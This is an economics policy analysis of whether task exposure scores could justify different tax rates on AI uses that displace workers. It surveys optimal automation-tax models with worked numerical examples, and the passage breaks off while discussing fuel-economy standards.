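# Can task exposure scores support differentiated taxes on AI automation?

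## What an application-specific levy would need to know

An application-specific levy is a tax on artificial intelligence whose rate depends on what people use the AI for, while a uniform levy charges the same rate on all use. Both belong to the older debate about robot taxes, which are taxes levied on machines or software because they replace labour. Setting different rates requires some basis, and exposure scores could provide one. An exposure score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how much of a task or occupation AI could do or greatly speed up. Economists have published several sets of these scores covering nearly every occupation in the United States. A government could charge more for AI aimed at high-scoring work and less for the rest. Whether it should depends largely on how well the scores predict who loses work.

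Suppose a legislature sets a 10% tax on spending on an AI customer-service agent and a 2% tax on spending on an AI assistant that marks suspicious spots on medical scans for a radiologist to check, reasoning that the first replaces staff while the second helps doctors. The economist Pascual Restrepo, cited by the trade outlet PYMNTS, objects to a tax on all computing power because it would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Separate rates seem to address his objection. Bills in Congress have begun to take a similar approach. According to Thomson Reuters, a co-sponsor of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act said it would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts".

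### The terms

A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks that goes with a job title. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations, begins its list of tasks for customer service representatives with talking to customers to give information, take orders, cancel accounts or hear complaints, and then lists keeping records of those conversations. Radiologists have more varied tasks. Reading images takes 36% of their time, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises an article in the magazine Works in Progress. Most of the rest is spent talking to patients, teaching and doing administration.

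*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides the most widely cited exposure scores. It counts a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality, and it builds an occupation's score up from its tasks. The paper uses these potential time savings as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". A radiologist who reads scans twice as fast and a representative whose employer no longer needs her can therefore have the same score.

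Adoption is the actual use of AI for a task by workers or firms, and it can lag far behind exposure. US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists use AI at all, according to the same Slashdot summary. Some newer scores, called observed exposure, are based on recorded use of AI systems for work tasks, so they come closer to measuring adoption than scores based on judgments of what AI could do.

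Augmentation is the use of AI that makes a worker more productive without taking over the job. Displacement is loss of work or pay for people whose tasks a technology takes over. One product can cause both. If an AI helps a representative settle twice as many complaints in a day, it has augmented her, but if the number of complaints stays the same, her employer needs half as many representatives. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) set a stricter test in *Building pro-worker AI*, where they call a technology pro-worker when it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's work makes the novice more productive but may still lower what the expert can charge.

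### From application to social cost

To justify the higher rate on the customer-service agent, a legislator has to show that the application performs certain tasks, that those tasks make up part of certain occupations, that employers adopt the application, that some workers lose jobs or pay as a result, and that their loss imposes a cost on society that the employer does not bear. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold, and an exposure score covers only the step from tasks to occupations.

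It is often hard to identify the tasks an AI application performs, because firms put general-purpose models to many uses and even a narrow product can do work outside its label. The *Customer Service Representatives* page on My Next Move, a federal careers site, excludes workers whose main duties are installation, sales, repair or technical support. An AI customer-service agent that talks a caller through resetting a router is therefore doing work from another occupation, which has its own exposure score.

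Effects on tasks are hard to translate into effects on occupations because the tasks in a job are connected. Software that read every scan perfectly would take over roughly a third of a radiologist's hours, but hospitals could manage with a third fewer radiologists only if they could divide the remaining work among fewer people. A list of tasks doesn't show whether they could.

Adoption depends on cost, regulation and how hard it is to fit a tool into a firm's existing work. Raghuram Rajan observes in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review) that many large companies are still running pilots and postponing hiring and firing decisions until costs become clearer. Two firms in the same industry, with the same occupations and exposure scores, may adopt AI years apart.

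Even the direction of AI's effect on employment after adoption is uncertain. Rajan notes that firms which produce more cheaply can cut prices and sell more, and that higher sales can raise employment. In radiology, the standard example, the average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and demand was growing fast (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, point out that the chief executives of America's leading AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers or complement them. They conclude from an extended model of automation that any fixed policy is too fragile, which weighs heavily against a schedule of rates that a legislature seldom revises.

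Setting the levy would finally require an estimate of the social cost of lost work. An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in prices. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that replacing labour is not in itself an externality but may produce several on a large scale, because displaced workers spend less, pay less tax and draw more on public support. They add that these workers have fewer jobs to move to if AI devalues the same skill in many occupations at once. The social cost of a lost job therefore varies, even when the same software replaces the worker. It is small if a call-centre representative finds similar work within a month, but may be large if she depended on the only call centre in town.

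A levy proportional to exposure scores can tax the less harmful application at a higher rate even when the scores are accurate. In a hypothetical example, one occupation scores 0.8 and another 0.4, so the rate is twice as high for applications aimed at the first. Employers adopt AI for a fifth of the exposed work in the first occupation and three fifths in the second. In both, half of the work that AI takes over ends in lost jobs or pay. The loss is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8% of the work, in the first occupation and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12%, in the second.

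### What exposure indicators can tell

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, took up the use of these scores in a research brief of February 2026. In the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), Rossana Merola and her co-authors accept that exposure indicators identify where AI is technically able to perform tasks, and so which occupations are likely to change. They call them "early warning indicators" and advise governments not to forecast job losses with them. They find five limits common to all such measures:

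- The task lists describe work as it is now. Nobody built a robot to repair typewriters, yet typewriter mechanics lost their trade when offices stopped using the machines.
- The measures leave out wages, the cost of adoption, and the extra demand that cheaper production can create.
- Institutions, ethics, infrastructure and the organisation of firms all affect whether anyone adopts a technology that works.
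- Someone has to do the rating, and experts, workers and AI models all bring their own biases to it.
- Most of the task data are American, and the same job title can cover different work elsewhere.

The ILO also objects that some researchers use exposure to mean the risk of automation, others the potential for augmentation, and others the likelihood of any change, while policymakers often use the three interchangeably. A tax schedule could not work if it confused these meanings, since a high score for augmentation potential might be a reason for a low rate.

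*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar drift in the use of the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Eloundou and colleagues scored whether a language model could help with economically valuable tasks. Policymakers now rely on those scores to decide which workers need protection and which regions are at risk.

A levy could still work without a forecast of how many representatives will be out of work in 2030, as long as the highly taxed applications did more damage per dollar of use, on average, than the lightly taxed ones. But setting a tax rate requires a much more reliable score than issuing a warning does. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes the scores as "conjecture", though it says they can help direct government support. A retraining grant that goes to the wrong occupation wastes some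 money, whereas a high tax on the wrong application discourages something useful for as long as the rate stays in place.

### What the levy is for

How much the scores matter depends on what the levy is meant to achieve, and its advocates have several things in mind.

Some supporters of AI taxes want to slow job displacement. Congressman Greg Casar, who proposes an AI tax with a higher rate for big corporations than for individual users, writes that one goal should be "to shift incentives to save jobs". A levy with this aim is a corrective tax, which sets a price equal to the harm an activity does to others. Faivre and Cen say that the base of such a tax should be as close as possible to the harmful activity and should be something the taxpayer can still reduce. Setting the rate therefore requires predicting, when a firm is deciding whether to buy an application, how much harm a little more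 use of it would do. Exposure scores look most useful for this aim.

Compensating workers instead requires knowing who lost work, how much pay they lost and for how long. Payroll records and unemployment claims provide most of this information, but only after the losses occur. The money can come from any source, and Faivre and Cen suggest that a redistributive tax may fall where the gains accumulate, such as on profits, even if it does not track each harmful act. Exposure scores might help an agency decide where to open retraining centres, but they have little to do with the tax rate.

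The remaining aim is to replace lost payroll tax. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings (2026), warn that AI threatens existing tax bases by reducing demand for human labour. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, puts taxes on labour at about three-quarters of federal revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites a forecast of $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion from corporations for 2026. To replace the lost revenue, the tax authority needs to know how much has been lost in wages, regardless of what happened to the workers who earned them.

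A plan to "tax the task" shows how far apart these aims can be. Fortune (2026) reported that its proposer was pitching it to state governors with the example of a hotel that replaces a housekeeper on $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2 an hour. Federal payroll tax takes 15.3% of her wage, or $4.28 an hour, half from the employer and half from the worker. A levy of $4.28 on each hour of robot work would replace that revenue but hardly discourage the hotel from switching. The robot and levy together would cost $6.28 an hour, while the housekeeper costs just over $30 with the employer's share of the tax. Saving her job would take a levy several times higher, which would raise nothing because the hotel would not use the robot.

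Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, make the general point that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. A single schedule of rates cannot achieve both well, so a legislature has to choose one before anyone can judge whether its exposure scores are accurate enough for that goal.

### How good is good enough

Suppose the aim is to slow displacement. Whether exposure scores predict job loss "well enough" still depends on what the levy would replace.

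A levy is better than no tax only if it prevents more harm from displacement than it causes by discouraging useful AI. A levy based on rough exposure scores might do this if displacement did serious harm and most of the taxed use displaced workers. Even with much better scores, it might fail if most of the taxed use augmented workers instead. The size of the harm therefore matters at least as much here as the quality of the scores.

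Exposure scores face a harder test when they must improve on a single rate for all AI use. A uniform token tax, which charges for the units of text or data that AI models process, requires no judgment about occupations. An application-specific levy improves on it only if the scores are right about the differences between applications and the gain exceeds the cost of drawing and enforcing lines between them. The uniform tax has its own defects, though they are unrelated to predicting who loses work. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) notes that each AI company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts on different models.

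A legislature could also tax actual layoffs, which would not require predicting job losses. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge as options separate from a robot tax. Wamhoff and colleagues think a tax on payroll cuts would be fairly straightforward where a call centre replaces its representatives with chatbots. They expect more difficulty with a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer junior lawyers without dismissing anyone, and with distinguishing cuts caused by automation from those caused by recession, outsourcing or a merger. A new company that uses machines from the start would have no payroll to cut and would pay nothing, while an older competitor would pay for every job it cut. An application-specific levy would apply to both the law firm and the new company, because it taxes the software regardless of who buys it, and it would apply before anyone lost a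 job. It would also apply to a call centre that kept all its staff and bought the customer-service agent to cover a night shift nobody wanted.

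## Theory: when taxing automation is optimal, and at what rate

Tax theory starts with a presumption against taxing the AI that businesses buy. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government with a full enough set of taxes on households should not tax business inputs, even if its other taxes distort people's choices. Robots and software are inputs whenever a firm uses them to make something else. Anyone who wants to tax them has to show which assumption of the proof fails, and the rate depends largely on which one it is.

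### Why business inputs should go untaxed

Suppose a bakery can make a day's bread with $300 of labour and $200 of machinery, or with $420 of labour and $100 of machinery. It picks the first method, which costs $500 rather than $520. A 30% tax on machinery raises the two totals to $560 and $550, so the bakery switches, and society now spends $520 of resources on bread that could be made with $500. The government gets $30. If it had raised the same $30 from a tax on bread, the bakery would have kept the cheaper method, and customers would have had to cover costs of $530 instead of $550.

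The switch does create $120 of extra work for bakers, and a government may care more about bakers than about the owners of machinery. Diamond and Mirrlees's model allows for this preference. The government can tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate, so it can raise bakers' take-home pay by cutting the tax on their wages while the bakery keeps using the cheapest method. A lower wage tax could therefore give bakers any benefit that a machinery tax could, without the waste.

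The proof depends on that full set of separate rates and on firms bearing the costs they cause. Economists who argue for taxing automation reject one of these assumptions or point out that actual taxes are far from those in the proof.

### An income tax that treats all workers alike

Income tax is based on earnings, so a typist and a software engineer with the same income pay the same tax. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) builds this limit into a model of the American economy with routine and non-routine workers. In the model, a robot is any input that can do routine workers' jobs and makes non-routine workers more productive.

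Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and a non-routine worker earns $80. The government wants to top up the income of people who earn $800 a week, which takes the routine worker 40 hours. The non-routine worker can earn $800 in ten hours and collect the same top-up, and she will if it is large enough, which limits how much the government can give. A tax on robots makes firms want more routine labour and less of the labour that works alongside robots, so the routine wage rises, say to $21, and the non-routine wage falls to $78. The routine worker now earns $840 in 40 hours, and the non-routine worker needs almost eleven hours to earn the same amount, so the government can offer a slightly larger top-up. The best tax rate balances this gain against the kind of waste that a machinery tax causes in the bakery.

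The argument holds only if the tax can change one kind of worker's wage relative to another's. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that if employers can swap one kind of worker for another at a fixed ratio, relative wages don't respond to the tax, and the government should again leave inputs untaxed.

Workers in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Raising pay for those already in routine jobs when robots become cheap therefore changes nobody's choice of occupation. Raising it for future routine workers would draw young people into jobs that robots are about to take. The best policy is therefore less generous to future routine workers, and the robot tax ends when the current ones retire.

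The estimated optimal tax rates on robots are modest and have changed between drafts. In their August 2020 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues put the optimal rate at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, the same figures as in their column for the economics site VoxEU. In December 2020 they lowered these to 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% for the decades beginning in 2018, 2028 and 2038. They also estimated that the US tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8% after the 2017 reform. By these estimates, the optimal policy would raise the existing tax by about three percentage points in the first decade and by almost nothing in the second, then reduce it below its current level from 2038.

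Guerreiro and colleagues' first draft, from September 2017, did not model different generations and reached a different conclusion. It found that robots should be taxed only while automation was partial. Once machines did all the routine work, routine workers earned no wages for a tax to raise, and the optimal rate fell to zero. If the government had only a simple income tax with no guaranteed minimum, the rate could reach 30%, but the results were poor for both efficiency and equality. The difference between 30% and 5% comes more from assumptions about the income tax and careers than from measurements of robots.

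A government would also find the plan hard to stick to, because in every later decade there will be routine workers who can no longer retrain, and a government that looks only forward would want to tax robots for their sake too. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government keeps its original promise. Their reasoning also doesn't support using the levy to replace lost payroll tax, as Bill Gates proposed in 2017, because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model.

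### A formula built on wage gaps

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, April 2022 draft) starts from the same limit on the income tax but assumes much less about how robots and workers divide the work. Its analysis requires only a technology's effect on wages at each point of the wage distribution.

Their formula is easiest to follow by adding one more dollar's worth of robots to the economy. The robots widen the gap between better-paid and worse-paid workers. Suppose the government adjusts the income tax so that nobody gains or loses overall. Because better-paid workers can now match a lower income in fewer hours, the adjusted tax schedule leaves people working slightly less, and income tax receipts fall. The best tax on that dollar of robots equals the receipts lost. Four numbers determine the loss at each income level:

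- the marginal income tax rate, which is the tax on the next dollar earned;
- workers' earnings as a multiple of total spending on robots;
- how strongly people's hours respond to their pay;
- how much the wage gap widens when the number of robots grows by 1%.

For the last of these, Costinot and Werning used estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how industrial robots affected wages in American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. A 10% rise in the number of robots widened the gap between neighbouring income groups by about 0.05% on average. Total US earnings were 245 times total spending on robots. The baseline tax was 4.28%, and other assumptions about tax rates and working hours gave a range of 3.83% to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the MIT news article on the paper's publication, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7%, so the estimate varies between versions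 but is in single digits in all of them.

Under this formula, the only wage effects that matter are changes in wage gaps, so a technology that cut everyone's pay by a tenth would call for no tax. For a given effect on relative wages, the rate is lower the more people spend on the technology. Costinot and Werning ran the same calculation for Chinese imports, which affected relative wages about as much as robots did. Earnings were only 26 times spending on those imports, and the optimal tariff was 0.07%. If businesses spend far more on AI than they did on industrial robots in 2007, the same effect on relative wages would justify a lower rate.

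The optimal tax rate can also fall while inequality grows. In a simplified version of the model, cheaper machines always widen the wage gap, but the optimal tax on them falls because each additional machine widens the gap by less than the one before. Costinot told Dizikes that this could happen even where people care deeply about redistribution. In this case, a tax meant to limit wage inequality should fall, not rise, as AI spreads.

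These small rates assume that the government also sets its income tax well. Costinot and Werning repeated the exercise with a flat income tax fixed at 27%. The best machine tax then ranged from a subsidy of 11%, for a government that cared little about inequality, to a tax of 126%, for one that cared only about the poorest. Even these extreme rates produced far smaller gains than reforming the income tax.

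In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2023) models an economy in which routine workers earn less than professionals and more than manual workers. A robot tax that raises routine workers' pay narrows their gap with professionals but widens their gap with manual workers, so the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy. In his model of the US economy, a subsidy is best while robots are expensive, and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper. Adjusting the income tax delivers most of the possible benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

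That result weakens the case for an application-specific levy. If taxing robots differently from all other machinery gains almost nothing, taxing one use of AI differently from another may not gain much either. The gain may be larger if some uses of AI reduce wages far more than others, but Thuemmel's model does not include such differences among robots.

### When AI reverses the wage gap

AI may hurt different workers than robots do. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual, and capital into AI and everything else. Traditional machinery raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while AI, which competes more directly with cognitive workers, lowers it.

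While cognitive workers are paid more than manual workers, AI narrows the pay gap, which makes redistribution easier. The best policy is then to subsidise AI and tax other machinery. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay below manual pay, more AI widens the gap. Manual workers could now match a cognitive worker's income in less time, so the government should tax AI and subsidise machinery and manual work. Growiec and colleagues put the turning point where cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs, but they give no rate. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everybody, doesn't change these conclusions.

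Workers in the model cannot change jobs, because each person's type is fixed for life. A cognitive worker's interest in manual work represents what relative wages would tempt people to do. In a real economy, some people would move, which would push manual wages down and delay the turning point. Still, a government could watch wage and employment records for large numbers of office workers retraining as electricians, without having to estimate what AI could do.

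### Taxes that already favour machines

A government may also have to correct a fault in its own tax code. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software, and that firms automate too much as a result. Bastani and Waldenström include this argument in *AI, Automation and Taxation* (2024), where they review reasons to tax income from capital. Wages are subject to income tax and the 15.3% payroll tax, while Guerreiro and colleagues' estimate for robots was 1.8%.

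If a worker would do an hour-long task for $20 but costs her employer $25 including taxes, and an untaxed AI system can do it for $23, the employer saves $2 by using the AI. Society loses $3 because it spends $23 on computing to replace work that cost $20. For another task that the AI can do for $5, automation is right with or without the difference in taxes. The waste is confined to marginal tasks, where the AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker or is cheaper only because of the tax.

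The direct remedy is to bring the two tax rates together. If a legislature can't do that, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo favour taxing automation only in the marginal tasks, which would reverse the decision at $23 but not the one at $5. A tax on all equipment would also raise equipment costs in work that machines took over decades ago. Restrepo objects to a tax on all computing power on similar grounds.

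The marginal-task tax comes closest of the taxes in this literature to an application-specific levy, but it would be hard to build from exposure scores. The test used by Eloundou and colleagues identifies tasks where AI saves a lot of time, but a marginal-task tax would spare tasks where AI is clearly worth using. A rate that rose with the score could therefore fall hardest on the automation that Acemoglu and his co-authors want to leave untaxed.

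### Harm to people outside the decision

The remaining arguments reject the assumption that firms bear the costs they cause. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make one of them in *Inefficient Automation*, as summarised by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A displaced worker may need months or years to find new work, and if she can't borrow against her future wages, she has to cut her spending in the meantime. Firms ignore that hardship when they decide to automate, so they automate too much. The case for intervening is strongest during the transition and among workers with little savings or credit. An analyst with a paid-off house and a call-centre worker with card debt could lose equally exposed jobs but suffer quite different harm.

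Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms impose a cost on one another when they automate. Displaced workers spend less, so every firm that sells to them loses some revenue. The firm that automates keeps all of the savings but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

The size of the tax follows in a few steps. Imagine an industry of N identical firms. A task costs the wage w when a person does it and c when AI does it, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to hand over than the last, and the extra cost is kα, where α is the share of tasks the firm has already automated and k measures the difficulty. A displaced worker recovers a share η of her wage from a new job or from benefits. Out of each dollar of income, workers spend a share λ on what the industry sells. The demand lost with each automated task is therefore

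ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Sales are spread evenly, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N of this itself. It goes on automating until the saving on one more task equals its own costs, s = ℓ/N + kα, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, and the share would be

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

A tax of τ on each automated task reduces the saving to s − τ, and each firm on its own then chooses (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. This matches the joint choice when τ + ℓ/N = ℓ, so the right tax is

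τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

The firm already bears ℓ/N of the damage, and the tax charges it for the part that falls on its rivals. The tax is therefore zero for a monopolist, which bears all the damage, and approaches ℓ as the number of firms grows. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs (η > 1), ℓ is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy.

One of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $30 an hour, has seven firms, an AI cost of $9, a saving of $21, λ of 0.5, η of 0.3 and k of $30. The lost demand ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $30, or $10.50. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. A tax of six sevenths of ℓ, or $9 a task, would bring them down to 35%. This is a 100% tax on the AI, whereas robot taxes in the models built on wage gaps are mostly below 7%.

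Much of the difference comes from λ. Half is a large share of income for workers to spend on one industry's output. Someone laid off by a phone company might spend 2% of her income on phone service, and with λ at 0.02 the tax falls from $9 to 36 cents. This formula leaves out the harm to other industries when she spends less on their products. But the baseline model also assumes that the owners who gain from automation spend nothing in the industry, and when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this, the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them narrows. They also acknowledge that they understate what consumers gain when AI raises output and prices fall, because they count money rather than goods.

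A tax on profits reduces the return on every choice in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the most profitable level of automation. To change that level, the tax has to fall on the automated tasks themselves, and the authorities would have to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records, procurement audits and mandatory reporting could make this roughly possible, and that even an imprecise rate would help. This presumes that the government can tell an automated task from an assisted one. In their model it can, because each automated task puts exactly one worker out of a job and augmentation doesn't occur. They cite the exposure estimates of Eloundou and colleagues as a measure of jobs with tasks open to automation, although those estimates also count tasks where AI assists workers.

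### Different rates for different uses

Most of these models set one rate for a whole technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, provides a case for varying the rate by use. It models a technology that many industries can adopt and that may turn out to be dangerous through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and some damage may be hard to undo, so adoption should begin slowly. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too fast. Applying one rule to every industry helps but generally can't restore the best outcome, because the potential damage differs by industry.

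A tax aimed at misuse of AI would rank industries differently from one aimed at job loss. A chatbot that gives medical advice may be risky but displace few people, while software that processes invoices poses no such risk but may displace many. Whichever harm is taxed, a uniform rate is too low for the most harmful uses and too high for the least harmful when harm varies. Policymakers setting industry rates would have to specify which harm the tax is meant to address.

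Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in their work on steering technological progress, argue that how good an innovation is for workers depends on whether it complements or replaces labour, how well paid the affected workers are compared with everyone else, and how large a part labour plays in producing the goods concerned. A government could subsidise the innovations that do well on these criteria and tax the rest. It might, for example, subsidise a tool that coaches customer-service representatives during calls and tax one that answers the calls in their place. Both tools are aimed at the same occupation, and its exposure score can't distinguish them because it describes the work rather than the product.

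Steering affects what developers build, whereas taxes on use affect whether firms buy existing software. A developer who expects a high tax on replacement tools may build assistance tools instead. This is the most attractive argument for differentiated rates, but rates set for this purpose are also the hardest to calibrate, because the government would have to judge products before anyone has used them.

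### The case for sparing AI capital

Korinek and Lee Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* is the fullest recent argument against taxing the AI that businesses use. They accept that labour tax revenue may shrink as AI takes over work, and show that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. They propose taxing consumption instead. A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It reaches the owners of capital when they spend, without discouraging them from building data centres or buying robots.

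Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI in final use but not in business use. They would accept a token tax on a consumer chatbot, but the same tax on AI in a factory or laboratory would pass from one stage of production to the next and raise the cost of everything made with it. Taxes on robots and computing power would discourage investment. In an article drawn from the same research, they compare a tax on computing to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

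This advice would nearly reverse a displacement levy's rates on the two products. An employer that replaces a call centre with an AI agent would pay no tax because it is a business buyer, while a student who asks a chatbot about French verbs would pay. Korinek and Lockwood do see a future role for taxing consumer goods at different rates, but for administrative reasons. As labour matters less, a government might tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that people can trade on a black market.

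They change their advice for a second, hypothetical stage, in which AI systems run firms by themselves and reinvest nearly everything. Little income would then reach human consumers, so a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, and taxes on robots and computing would become appropriate. Under simple assumptions, the best annual tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4%.

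The force of this argument depends on the tax's purpose. Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a way to raise revenue, not to steer technology or correct harm, and they include steering technology towards tools that assist workers in their list of preparations for the transition. Their argument against funding government with robot taxes is strong, but it doesn't refute Beraja and Zorzi or Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who would tax automation even if the government needed no more revenue. The urgency is also open to question. Bastani and Waldenström found that labour's share of national income in OECD countries, after depreciation, was between 70% and 90% in 1995 and much the same in 2021. The United States was among the exceptions, with a decline.

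### What the government would have to measure

A tax authority would need different information under each argument. Some of it is already in official statistics, and the rest would require new surveys or access to company records.

| Argument | What the government must measure | Does an exposure score supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | How many workers can no longer change occupation; the pay gap between replaceable workers and those who gain; how far a tax would narrow it | Only a rough list of replaceable occupations |
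| Costinot and Werning | The technology's effect on wages at each income level; total spending on it; how hours respond to pay; income tax rates | No |
| Thuemmel | The price of the technology; its effect on pay in high-, middle- and low-wage occupations | Only which occupations it might affect |
| Growiec and colleagues | Cognitive pay relative to manual pay; moves between the two kinds of work | No; wage and job records do |
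| Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo | The cost of AI and of labour in each task; the tax on each | No; time saved is only part of the cost |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers' savings and access to credit; how long they take to find new work | No |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Wages; income recovered after displacement; workers' spending in the industry; the number of competitors; tasks automated by each firm | No |
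| Acemoglu and Lensman | The likelihood and cost of misuse in each industry | No |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Whether a product assists or replaces workers; the relative pay of those affected; labour's part in production | Only a score that separates assistance from replacement could help, and only with the first |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Whether the buyer is a consumer or a business | No, and none is needed |

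Exposure scores come closest to being useful in models that first sort workers into those a technology replaces and those it helps. Even there, the scores would need to show whether the technology replaces or helps a worker, as well as how strongly it affects them, since in Guerreiro and colleagues' model routine workers lose from robots and non-routine workers gain.

Several of the missing quantities describe what happens to people after they lose work, and these can differ greatly between occupations with the same score. Suppose two occupations both score 0.6 and pay $30 an hour, in industries of seven firms where workers spend half their income. Displaced workers soon recover 90% of their old pay in the first occupation but only 30% in the second. The formula in *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a tax of about $1.29 a task for the first and $9 for the second. If workers in a third occupation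 with the same score moved to better-paid jobs, the formula would produce a subsidy for automating faster.

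## Theory: how accurate a score must be to set different rates

Occupations with the same exposure score can call for very different taxes, so a schedule based on scores will set many rates wrong, but it could still improve on a single rate. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to measure the improvement when a government levies a corrective tax on a proxy, something it can observe that is only loosely related to the harm. The measure is the R-squared from regressing the harm on the proxy, which is the share of the variation in harm that the proxy predicts. If the R-squared is 0.3, the best tax on the proxy achieves 30% of the improvement that a perfectly targeted tax would make over a single rate.

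### Why large errors cost so much

Suppose firms spend $100 million a year on an AI application that does 25 cents of harm per dollar, and each cent of tax per dollar cuts that spending by $1 million. The right tax is 25 cents. If the government charges 15 cents, firms go on spending $10 million that the right tax would have stopped. The harm from that excess spending exceeds its net benefit to firms by 0 to 10 cents per dollar, or 5 cents on average, so the total loss is $500,000 a year. If the government charges 5 cents, the excess spending and the average loss per dollar both double, so the total loss is $2 million. Charging 35 cents also loses $500,000, because it stops $10 million of spending whose net benefit would have exceeded its harm.

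The loss therefore grows with the square of the error in the tax rate. If buyers of every application respond equally to price, the best schedule minimizes the sum of squared errors, as ordinary regression does. The regression line then gives the best tax at each value of the proxy, and its R-squared is the share of the loss under a single rate that the schedule removes.

### Four applications

An invented example has four applications, each with $100 million of spending and the same price response as before. The last two score "high" because both are aimed at customer-service representatives. Figures are in cents per dollar spent, and a minus sign means the tax is too low.

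| Application | Harm | Score | Error with one rate of 10 | Error with rates of 5 and 15 | Error with rates of 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-marking tool for radiologists | 0 | Low | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Invoice-processing software | 10 | Low | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Coaching tool for representatives | 5 | High | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Customer-service agent | 25 | High | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Mean squared error | | | 87.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |

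The best single rate is the average harm, 10 cents. With two rates, the best rate for each group is its average harm, 5 cents for low scores and 15 cents for high scores. The mean squared error falls from 87.5 to 62.5, a drop of 29%, so the R-squared is 0.29. The yearly loss falls from $1.75 million to $1.25 million.

If the government doubles the spread and charges 0 and 20, the error goes back to 87.5 and the gain disappears, even though the score is as accurate as before. The agent's rate is closer to the right one, but the coaching tool is taxed at four times the harm it does.

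With no tax, the loss would be $3.75 million. A single rate of 10 cents saves $2 million of that, and varying the rate by score saves another $500,000. The R-squared measures only what differentiation adds to a well-chosen single rate.

### Getting the spread right

Let k be the spread the government charges divided by the best spread, so that k is 1 for rates of 5 and 15 and 2 for rates of 0 and 20. Keeping the average rate right, the share of the possible gain that the schedule captures is

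R² × (2k − k²).

The term 2k is the benefit of moving each group's rate towards its average harm, and k² is the loss from moving the rates of applications that don't resemble the rest of their group. At half the best spread, the schedule achieves three-quarters of the maximum gain from using the score. At double the best spread it achieves no gain, and at triple it causes a loss three times as large as the maximum gain. A legislature that is unsure of the right spread should therefore choose a narrow one.

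### What happened with cars

In a 2018 working paper version, Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to American fuel-economy standards, which work like a tax that rises with a model's rated fuel consumption. They consider the harm from the carbon dioxide a car emits over its life, which also depends on how far people drive it before scrapping it. They took odometer readings from California's emissions inspections, used registration records to see when cars went out of use, and calculated average lifetime fuel use for each type of vehicle.

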